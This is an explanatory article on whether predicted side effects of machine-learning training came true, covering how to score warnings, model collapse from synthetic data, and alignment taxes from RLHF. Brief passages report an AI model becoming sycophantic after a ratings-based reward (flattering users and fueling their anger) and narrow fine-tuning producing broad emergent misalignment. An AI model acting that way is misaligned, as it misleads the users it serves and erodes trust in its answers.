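# Predicted side effects of machine learning training that did not appear or proved minor

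## What counts as a warned-of side effect, and when was the warning false?

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have often warned that a particular way of training would have harmful side effects, such as making models lose abilities, get worse as they grew, or push users toward political extremes. Some of these predictions came true. In other cases the harm never appeared, was too small to matter, or came from the way researchers had measured it. Sorting the cases takes some knowledge of how training works and a definition of "warning" that includes only predictions that could turn out false.

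### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as layers of connected nodes through which data flows. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model does with an input. During training, an algorithm checks the model's output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve a score, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The score is called the training objective, and improving it can mean raising or lowering it. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, the objective is usually the error in predicting the next word of a text. For a system that picks posts for a social media feed, it may be the amount of time users spend on those posts.

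*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers make a model that predicts web text into a better assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used training method. Ouyang's team at OpenAI applied it to the language model GPT-3 in three steps. The team first hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned the model on those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language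 model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the output of a small model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights.

### Why pushing one quantity moves others

A side effect is a change in a system's behavior that training causes but that is not part of the training objective. Side effects are common because the same weights produce all of a model's behavior, so changing them to improve the score can also change behavior that the score does not measure.

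Let L be the error that training lowers, and let B be some other property of the model, such as its score on a history test. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L, in the direction that lowers L fastest. To a first approximation, B then changes by −η(∇B · ∇L), which is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular or one of them is zero. Otherwise B rises or falls. Shared weights are therefore a reason to expect that something else will change, but they are not enough to predict what will change, by how much, or whether the change will be for the worse.

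After RLHF, GPT-3 could follow some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although the fine-tuning data contained very few of either. But it did worse on several public language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax".

Objectives also leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of a complicated environment does not penalize damage to the others, so a system may cause a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task. The paper adds that side effects are likely to be harmful on average, because they disturb surroundings that people may have arranged to their liking. This is a good reason to look for harm, but it applies to nearly every objective that anyone has trained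 on, so it is not enough to identify which practices will do damage.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fueled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI initially assessed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

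The other case was mostly comic. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins for no good reason. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which used a reward that happened to favor metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality, but goblins became more frequent again with GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

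### What a warning has to contain

A warning is a dated public claim that a named training practice will cause a named harmful side effect. Scoring a warning also requires the expected size of the effect, the conditions under which it should appear, and a deadline.

Few predictions in public life meet that standard. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that prominent pundits describe vivid scenarios without giving the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so no one can assess their accuracy. He contrasted them with entrants in forecasting tournaments, who must give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within set periods.

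A warning can be worded so loosely that no result counts against it. An invented example, dated March 2023, is "Fine-tuning chatbots on customer-service transcripts could seriously damage their reasoning." If a company did this and the chatbot's score on a mathematics test fell by two points, the author could claim confirmation, and a critic could reply that two points is not serious damage. If the score did not move, the author could answer that the warning only said "could", that mathematics tests do not measure reasoning, or that the damage is still to come.

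A precise version might read: "If a developer fine-tunes a general chatbot on at least 50,000 customer-service transcripts, with no other text mixed in, its score on this fixed set of 500 school mathematics problems will fall by ten percentage points or more. This will happen in released products by the end of 2025." A fall of only two points, or no fall at all, would make this prediction false. The author has also specified the training data, so they can't later excuse a failed prediction by saying the developer used the wrong kind.

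Both versions still lack a probability, and words are a poor substitute for one. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes an exercise in which workshop participants put a number on the phrase "fair chance"; their answers ran from 15% to 75%. Researchers who measure forecasting accuracy therefore generally want clearly described events and numerical probabilities, but *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that most published forecasts offer neither. The probability matters for judging the person who gave the warning. If they put the chance of harm at 30%, the absence of harm doesn't by itself show that they were mistaken, and only a long run of such warnings could show whether 30% was right. The individual warning still counts as one that did not come true.

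Anyone reviewing old warnings will have to infer some of these missing parts from the surrounding text. Two careful readers may infer them differently, which limits how exact any later tally can be.

### Four cells and two rates

Weather forecasters have scored yes-or-no predictions since the nineteenth century, and the same method works for warnings about training. Each training practice falls into one of four cells, depending on whether someone warned of a harmful effect and whether that effect occurred. The counts below, for 50 practices, are invented.

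| | Effect happened | Effect did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned** | Hit: 4 | False alarm: 6 |
| **Not warned** | Miss: 2 | Correct negative: 38 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false. Six of the ten warnings were false, so the ratio is 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless practices that researchers warned about. They warned about six of the 44 harmless practices, so the rate is about 14%. Most warnings were therefore wrong, even though researchers gave no warning about most harmless practices.

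The gap between the false positive rate and the false alarm ratio widens as more harmless practices that nobody warned about are counted. Adding another 100 lowers the false positive rate to about 4%, while the false alarm ratio stays at 60%. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, illustrates the same difference with a made-up year of rain forecasts. No rain fell on 32% of the days with a rain forecast, but only 15% of the dry days had a rain forecast. In real forecasts of rare events, the fourth cell, which counts cases where the event was neither forecast nor observed, can be far larger than the rest of the table combined, as it is in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, an analysis of tornado predictions from 1884.

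Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *Corrigendum* (2009), in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, was published partly to correct its authors' use of "false alarm rate" where they meant "ratio". They also surveyed 26 articles that used the terms and found that ten used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. In meteorology, the "false alarm rate" is the false positive rate, which EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* compares to false positives on a medical test.

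For machine learning, the false alarm ratio is more useful than the false positive rate, and it is the only one anybody could hope to estimate. It measures how often warnings turn out to be wrong, which is what a developer who has just heard one wants to know. The false positive rate requires a count of harmless practices that drew no warning. Nobody keeps such a list, and it is unclear what would go on it, since training can be divided into any number of separate practices.

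### The possible verdicts

The cell for "warned and did not happen" is too crude because it combines warnings that were wrong with warnings that people heeded in time. The other cells are also flawed, because an effect can be real but tiny, or can exist only in the measurements. Six verdicts cover these cases, and the chatbot example can illustrate each one.

| Verdict | Meaning | In the invented example |
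|---|---|---|
| Came true | The effect appeared at about the predicted size, or larger | The score falls by 12 points |
| Minor | The effect is real but much smaller than the warning claimed, or too small to matter in use | The score falls by two points |
| Artifact | The metric, prompt, baseline or tuning of the study produced the apparent effect | The score falls by 12 points, but only because the testers gave the two models different prompts |
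| False alarm | The stated conditions held, nobody took effective precautions, and the effect was absent or negligible | The score does not change |
| Averted | The effect would have appeared, but precautions prevented it | Developers mix in other text and the score holds; a trial run without the mix loses 12 points |
| Unresolved | The conditions have not yet arisen, or nobody has measured the outcome | No developer has used that many transcripts |

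The line between a minor effect and a negligible one is a matter of judgment, and moving it changes the number of false alarms. Calling a side effect "averted" requires evidence, such as the trial run in the table, because otherwise anyone could defend a failed warning by pointing to some precaution.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study of environmental and health scares for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner called a warning false only if they had at least "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm. They took this to mean 67–95% on a scale that climate scientists use. Where the evidence was uncertain or disputed, they recorded the case as unresolved. They found that people had often mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety, which is also an easy mistake to make about a training practice that nobody has tested properly.

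Their "false positives", unlike the false alarms defined above, include only cases in which a regulator acted on the suspected risk. The definition for machine learning is nearly the opposite, because it includes only cases in which nobody took effective precautions. A count made under one definition therefore does not transfer directly to the other.

### Effects in the laboratory and effects in use

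A warning can be a false alarm even if the experiment behind it was sound. To make an effect visible, experimenters isolate one practice, apply it heavily and leave out countermeasures. Commercial developers mix their data, test as they go, and often stop training early to save money. If the warning was about the experimental conditions and no developer has ever met them, it is unresolved. If the warning was that ordinary use would cause harm, and the practice came into ordinary use without causing that harm, the warning was a false alarm. Much of the dispute over model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output, depends on this distinction.

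The warning that ordinary commercial fine-tuning will cause broad misbehavior is unresolved on the evidence so far. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the effect robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but also cites work in which the measured amount shifted substantially when researchers scored identical outputs with a different judge or threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to replicate the effect and found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), according to a summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In one model, stopping the training early removed it. These results give reason to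 doubt that everyday fine-tuning will usually produce the effect, but they fall well short of showing that the warning was false, partly because the positive results clustered among the largest models tested.

Tests before release can also miss harms that appear in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. For example, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users.

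### Why the failed warnings matter

Accounts of ignored warnings usually start from a harm and work backward to somebody who predicted it. The European Environment Agency's first volume on the subject, published in 2001, consisted entirely of cases in which early warnings existed and no preventive action followed. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite kind, but Hansen and Tickner report that no suitable ones emerged. Readers can learn from such a collection what happens when a true warning is ignored, but not how often warnings of that sort are true.

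The GPT-4o episode is similar. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI had ignored its expert testers. Some testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI later called the decision to go ahead the wrong one. But those testers did not specify an effect or its size, and the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, makes such a remark look clearer than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it did not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. Their unease before this launch was weak evidence of a problem if they felt that way about nearly every update, but OpenAI had much less excuse for going ahead if this was the first time.

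## Did training on AI-generated data make models collapse?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, language models have generated a growing share of that text. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) warned that this would damage later models. They reported that training on model-generated content causes "irreversible defects" because the tails of the original data disappear, meaning rare cases such as unusual words, obscure facts and minority dialects. This degradation became known as model collapse.

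A year later, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, titled *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They now blamed "indiscriminate use" of generated content. The 2023 wording had implied that ordinary use of synthetic data does damage. Adding "indiscriminate" narrowed the claim to careless use, so evidence that careful use is harmless would count against only the 2023 version. Neither abstract specifies how large the damage should be or when it should appear.

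The *Nature* paper describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variety. The main cause is that every dataset is finite, so rare cases can drop out by chance each time a model generates the data for its successor. Limits on what a network can represent and imperfections in how it learns add to the error.

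### The experiment behind the warning

Shumailov's team fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split the training set into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated this for several generations. They ran the experiment five times.

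The team measured the damage by the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text lowered OPT-125M's perplexity from 115 to 34. When the team kept no real text for later generations, the models were "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean an increase of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. The team found only minor degradation when it mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data.

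The sample outputs look worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The team thought repetition might be the cause and penalized it, but the later models then did even worse.

The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the effect stronger because beam search looks for highly probable continuations and so passes over unusual ones. Other researchers later found that a different way of favoring probable text also speeds up the damage considerably.

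### How the warning grew

Press accounts left out the conditions. *Scientific American* wrote in 2023 that AI-generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model trained on it (quoted in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). The *Wall Street Journal* compared the practice to inbreeding. The education company DeepLearning.AI asked in the headline of its article *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* whether training on generated output could "doom AI's future", but wrote in the text that model collapse was "not a near-term risk, and perhaps not any risk at all".

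The *Nature* paper led many people to write off synthetic data altogether, according to *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. But in the paper's own experiment, models trained on 90% generated text degraded only slightly, which contradicts the claim that even small amounts of generated text make models collapse.

### A worked example with a bell curve

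The mathematics of model collapse is easiest to follow when the model is only a bell curve. Suppose the real data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ². A model consists of an estimated mean and variance, and each generation supplies n = 100 numbers.

Consider first what happens if each generation's data replace all earlier data.

1. The average of 100 real numbers misses μ₀ by a random amount, whose expected square is σ²/n, or 0.01σ². This is the first model's error.
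2. The first model then generates 100 new numbers, and the second model takes their average. That average misses the first model's mean by another random amount with expected square σ²/n. Nothing pulls it back toward μ₀, because the real numbers are gone.
3. The misses are as likely to be upward as downward, whatever happened before, so their cross-terms average out to zero and the expected squares add up. After t generations the total is tσ²/n.

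After 50 generations, the expected squared error is 50 × 0.01σ² = 0.5σ², so the fitted mean is typically off by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the first model.

Step 3 assumes that the expected fitted variance stays at σ², which is exactly true with the standard unbiased estimate. But in nearly every run, the variance eventually shrinks toward zero, and the average stays at σ² only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. With n = 100, the median variance falls to about 60% of σ² after 50 generations and to less than 1% after 500. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) estimate that the variance shrinks on a time scale of roughly n generations, so models trained on larger datasets collapse more slowly.

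Now suppose that each new batch joins the earlier data and every model trains on the whole collection.

1. The first model is the same as before, with an expected squared error of σ²/n.
2. At generation t the collection holds t batches of equal size. The newest batch has a weight of 1/t in the overall average, so its random miss moves the fitted mean by only 1/t as much as it did under replacement.
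3. Squaring that shift gives an added error of σ²/(nt²). The total after t generations is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).
4. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. The expected squared error therefore stays below about 0.016σ².

This calculation treats the fitted variance as constant, although it falls slightly. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) drops that simplification and derives a limit of σ²(1 − sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)). For n = 100, this limit is 0.0164σ², and by the paper's variance formula the expected variance levels off at about 98% of the original.

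After 50 generations, the error under replacement is about 30 times as large as under accumulation, partly because accumulation gives later models more data. If each model trained on a dataset of the same growing size, but generated entirely by its immediate predecessor, the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 and the error 0.045σ². That sum has no upper limit, so the error would keep growing, though slowly.

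Accumulating data prevented collapse, but the added synthetic data did not improve the estimate. The first model's error was 0.01σ², and adding 49 batches of synthetic data raised it slightly. Adding 49 batches of real data instead would have cut the error to 0.0002σ².

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Actual language models show the same contrast. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 from scratch on TinyStories, a set of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The team then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on the old and new stories together.

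The table gives the models' error on held-out stories, measured as cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity), so lower is better. Temperature controls how varied the generated text is. It was 1.0 except where the table gives 0.3, which favors the most probable words.

| Model | 1st generation | 4th, accumulated | 4th, replaced | 10th, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
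| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Every model got worse with replacement, and none did with accumulation. In the second row, where the generation method produced less varied text, replacement did several times as much damage, and accumulation still prevented it.

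Accumulated datasets are larger, which could by itself explain the better scores. To test this, Gerstgrasser's team ran a control in which the data were entirely synthetic but grew at the same rate. The GPT-2 model's error still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so size explains only part of the difference. But the control does not show that the synthetic stories were useful. Error in the accumulation runs fell from 1.82 to 1.74, and some or all of that improvement may have come from training later models for more steps.

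TinyStories is itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. Its small vocabulary and simple plots leave fewer rare cases for a model to lose than ordinary web text does. The experiment is therefore good evidence about average error but weak evidence about the loss of rare cases.

The same team found that accumulating data also kept error roughly constant in models that generate molecular structures. In models that generate faces, it only slowed the deterioration, and minor details such as glasses and accessories became rarer in the generated faces. The models could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

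Kazdan's team repeated the comparison in the three settings that Shumailov's group had used: bell curves, smoothed density estimates and fine-tuned language models. Their language models were versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, fine-tuned on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings. Accumulation avoided it, although the simplest density estimates still got worse very slowly unless the researchers reduced the smoothing as the data grew.

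The *Nature* team kept some real data in one of its runs, but Schaeffer, in *Comments on Shumailov et al*, objects that the team still replaced the other 90% each time and kept the dataset the same size. Developers do not discard existing web data after training a model. Schaeffer co-wrote both experimental papers on accumulation and the 2025 position paper, so these rebuttals are not independent of one another. However, Marchi and colleagues separately obtained the same 1/t² pattern in theoretical work, as Gerstgrasser's team notes.

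### Limits of keeping the real data

Accumulating data requires more computing power for each new model, because each trains on a larger collection than the last. Developers may not have enough if AI text grows faster than their budgets. Kazdan's team therefore tested a version in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. They ran it in five settings, including training small language models from scratch on TinyStories.

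With a fixed budget, error in every setting ended up higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually leveled off. Kazdan and colleagues describe this as "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation".

The effect of synthetic data also depends on how much real data is available. The same researchers fine-tuned the 2-billion-weight Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding a modest amount of synthetic data helped, and the best amount was also around 1,024 examples. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always increased the error. Some models trained only on real data did better than models trained on ten times as much real data mixed with synthetic data. The test used unfiltered output and a single round of generation, so ordinary contamination can harm a model even without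 repeated rounds of training on model output.

More recent theory shows that keeping the original data is not always enough to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) examines maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model settings that make the training data most probable. Training a language model to predict the next word is one example. In the paper's setup, as in the accumulation experiments, synthetic data are gradually added to the real data. The paper proves that collapse is avoidable even as the real share falls toward zero, under assumptions close to the standard ones for proving that such estimates become accurate with enough data.

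The paper shows that without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even when all the original data remain in the training set. A method can collapse even if it would find the right answer given unlimited real data. Textbook assumptions of this sort usually require the probabilities to change smoothly with the model's parameters, and different parameter values to produce distinguishable data. Large neural networks do not clearly satisfy these conditions, since many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. The counterexamples prove that accumulating data does not always prevent collapse, but they are constructed cases and do not imply that language models behave the same way.

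According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a "strong" form of model collapse can occur when as little as 0.1% of the training data is synthetic. In this form, adding more data stops reducing the model's error, but the model does not necessarily get worse.

A simple calculation shows how different those two outcomes can be. Suppose that 0.1% of a dataset comes from a faulty source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. The average of the whole dataset is then wrong by 0.001 standard deviations, and adding more data with the same mixture will not fix it. The resulting squared error is one millionth of σ², the same as the expected squared random error from a million real examples. More data therefore stops helping only once the estimate is already very accurate. The proof by Dohmatob's group is more complicated and concerns regression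 models, and a worse source or a larger share of faulty data would increase the remaining error. Still, the percentage of faulty data is not enough to predict the harm.

### Eight meanings of one term

Some of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper.

| Definition | What has to happen |
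|---|---|
| Catastrophic increase in error | Performance on real data gets drastically worse, though papers often leave "drastically" undefined |
| Any increase in error | Performance is worse at all than with real data alone |
| Diverging error | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Collapsing variance | Outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling law | Additional data improve the model less than expected |
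| Lost or blended modes | Whole clusters of real data disappear or merge, such as two distinct kinds of image |
| Lost tails | Rare real cases disappear |
| Hallucinated data | Models produce things that would not occur in the real data |

Under the second definition, almost any imperfect synthetic data will cause collapse, because even a rise in error from 2.00 to 2.01 counts. The third definition requires an endless process, so no finite experiment can directly establish collapse in this sense. Readers of a paper that proves one kind of collapse may therefore worry about a different kind.

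Schaeffer and colleagues find a mismatch between definition and proof in the original warning. Shumailov's team defined early collapse as the loss of tails, but what they proved, for bell curves, is that the expected distance between the model and the real data grows without limit. That distance depends on both the mean and the spread. The spread contributes only a bounded amount even when it shrinks to nothing, so the unlimited growth comes from the drift of the mean. Both effects are real, but the growing distance does not measure the loss of tails.

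The OPT-125M experiment is equally ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 version, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. They argue that the models did not collapse in the sense of diverging error, lost modes or lost tails. Shumailov's team counted the result as collapse because later models generated text that the original model would never have produced, which fits the last definition in the table.

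Two research teams drew opposite conclusions from the same figure. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on human faces, keeping the real photographs and adding generated ones. A standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team concluded that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

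Alemohammad's team counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's counted only an increase that continues without limit. They did not disagree about the numbers. Neither definition would be very useful to a developer. If error doubles and then stays there, the images are noticeably worse, but later generations of models won't become useless.

### The web and the leading models

These experiments all trained on Wikipedia text, children's stories or sets of instructions rather than a crawl of the web, and one model or a short series of models supplied all the synthetic data. Text on the web comes from many models and many people, and users choose what to post.

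The share of AI text online is hard to establish, and Shumailov and colleagues noted that it was unclear how anyone could track generated content at scale. The amount of text that AI companies produce gives only a loose upper limit, because most chatbot answers never appear on a public page. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the company's output at about 100 billion words a day in February 2024, which Schaeffer and colleagues equate with a thousandth of all the words that humanity produces daily. Schaeffer and colleagues also put the stock of available training text at about a quadrillion tokens. A year of OpenAI's output at the February 2024 rate would be roughly 36 trillion words, or only a few percent of that stock, even if every word had gone online. Other companies also produce text, however, and volumes change quickly.

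A direct test would train identical models on equal amounts of text from two web crawls, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after. If the newer crawl gave worse results, the cause could be AI text or any other change in the web, such as publishers blocking crawlers. Equal results would rule out severe damage from the current level of contamination, but they would not test the recursive part of the warning, which concerns many generations of models and a rising share of AI text. To detect lost tails, researchers would also have to test both models on rare material.

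The steady improvement of leading models is weaker evidence than such a test, because too many other things improved at the same time. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Schaeffer adds that the number of chips rose from about 2,000 to 16,000. Scores would still have gone up even if synthetic text had made each model somewhat worse than it would otherwise have been. Measuring that loss would require an equally large model trained without AI text.

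Average scores also hide damage to rare cases. If 1% of a test's questions cover obscure subjects and a model's accuracy on them falls from 60% to 30%, its overall score drops by only 0.3 percentage points. A small gain on the other questions would conceal that drop.

Rising scores count against the strongest version of the warning. Transformer reports that Meta used synthetic data extensively in Llama 3.1 to fill gaps in human-written material, such as multilingual examples and examples of using web searches. Hugging Face trained a small model called Cosmo 1B mainly on synthetic text. If small quantities were enough to ruin a model, these systems should have failed. The press version of the warning is therefore close to a false alarm, although developers also filter their data and may have averted some of the harm. The *Nature* warning about indiscriminate use is unresolved, since no major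 developer is known to train successive models only on their predecessors' unchecked output.

### Rare words, small languages and code

The main remaining concern is the loss of rare data in the tails of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the catastrophic predictions but still expect some real tail data and modes to be lost, although they do not know how much or how quickly. They add that the harm often falls disproportionately on particular subgroups of people. *Context Collapse* likewise concludes that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophe but that synthetic data remain a problem for scaling and generalization.

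Models lose the tails of their data much faster than they collapse completely. In a simple case, a model only copies the word frequencies in its training text, and each generation's output replaces the previous text. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time until only one word is left grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a dataset the size of the public web, this would take trillions of generations. But a word that occurs only once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, and it can't come back. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a word is forgotten is approximately proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text.

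Adding generated data to the real data, rather than replacing it, keeps every real sentence in the pool, but a model with limited training compute may not train on all of them. If the pool contains 50 batches of equal size, one of them real, and the model trains on a random sample the size of one batch, a given real sentence has only a 2% chance of being included. Developers can select data more carefully than this if they know which rare material they want to keep.

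Languages with little written text are vulnerable to collapse for the same reason. Most of their vocabulary occurs only a few times, and a modest amount of machine-written text can exceed everything people have written. Yet these languages have the most to gain from synthetic data, which *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* calls valuable for translation into languages with few speakers. The Gemma results showed a similar benefit when real examples were scarce. An initial batch of synthetic text might therefore improve a model for a small language, but repeated training on it could gradually remove words and constructions that the first model rarely used.

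Developers can run a generated program and discard it if it fails, a check that isn't possible for most prose. Transformer reports that AI companies check synthetic data this way for programming and mathematics. Such checks remove many errors but do little to preserve variety, because a hundred nearly identical solutions can all pass the same test even if a less common method or programming library has disappeared. If programmers publish AI-written code and developers train the next models on it, those models could remain correct on common tasks while becoming less able to handle unusual ones. This is an inference from how the checks work, and testing it would require tracking rare methods and libraries through several generations of models.

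## Did training for safety, fairness or robustness cost models their accuracy?

Developers usually want more from a model than accuracy. A chatbot should refuse to help plan a bank robbery, a program that ranks people for public services should not overlook one ethnic group, and an image classifier should not mistake a cat for a truck because someone slightly changed the pixels. Researchers have often predicted that training for safety, fairness or robustness must reduce accuracy.

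The prediction that these goals would reduce accuracy rests partly on simple mathematics. If a second goal, such as fairness, rules out some settings of a model's weights, the best possible accuracy can fall or stay the same but cannot rise, because every remaining setting was also available before. This argument does not show how large any drop would be. It also has little bearing on real training, which stops well short of the best possible model, so adding a second goal can move the weights to a setting that improves both accuracy and performance on that goal.

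### Helpful and harmless assistants

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) stated the general concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, so that a model made helpful, honest and harmless would be weaker than a raw one. The paper did not specify how large the tax would be or which methods would cause it, so this was closer to an open question than to a testable prediction.

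Askell's team at the AI company Anthropic first tested a mild form of alignment that required no training. They put a 4,600-word prompt before each task, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion weights. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size. Changing the format of the questions changed Lambada scores much more than the prompt did. The team warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

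RLHF is a stronger intervention, and it did have one. The losses that Ouyang and colleagues found in GPT-3 were on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, and on translation from French to English. Their remedy was to keep training the model on its original kind of data during RLHF. Leaving out a term that holds the model near its starting point, the combined objective is to maximize

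E[r(x, y)] + γ · E[log p(z)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and p(z) is the probability that the language model assigns to a text z from the pre-training data. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the second term (*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023), and γ = 0 gives ordinary RLHF. If a change in the weights raises the reward but makes the model worse at predicting pre-training text, a drop in the second term now offsets some of the gain in the first. Mixing in pre-training data greatly reduced the performance losses, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before.

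A month later, Anthropic reported almost no losses in its larger models, without this remedy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes and tested them on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, science and language. The small models did much worse after RLHF, a loss the team called severe "alignment taxes". The models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved on zero-shot tests, which give the model only the question, except on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They did as well as before on few-shot tests, which first show the model some solved examples. RLHF also made models that the team had already fine-tuned on code better at programming.

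The difference between zero-shot and few-shot results suggests that RLHF made the models better at using what they knew, rather than teaching them more science or history. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the tester wants. If RLHF mainly taught the models to work this out from the question alone, it would help most when there were no examples, which is what Bai's team found.

It is less clear why OpenAI found losses where Anthropic found gains. Different tests explain part of the disagreement, since Anthropic's seven did not include translation, but both companies used HellaSwag and got opposite results. Bai and colleagues expected larger models to forget less, which fits their own results, but size can hardly be the full explanation because OpenAI's largest model had 175 billion weights. The two companies also collected different feedback and prepared their models differently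 before RLHF. Neither company ran the other's method on its own models, so nobody can say which of these differences mattered.

Anthropic did find a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, because the safest reply to a dangerous request is often unhelpful. Larger reward models were better at handling both at once. A test of science questions would not show whether an assistant had become too cautious.

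### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

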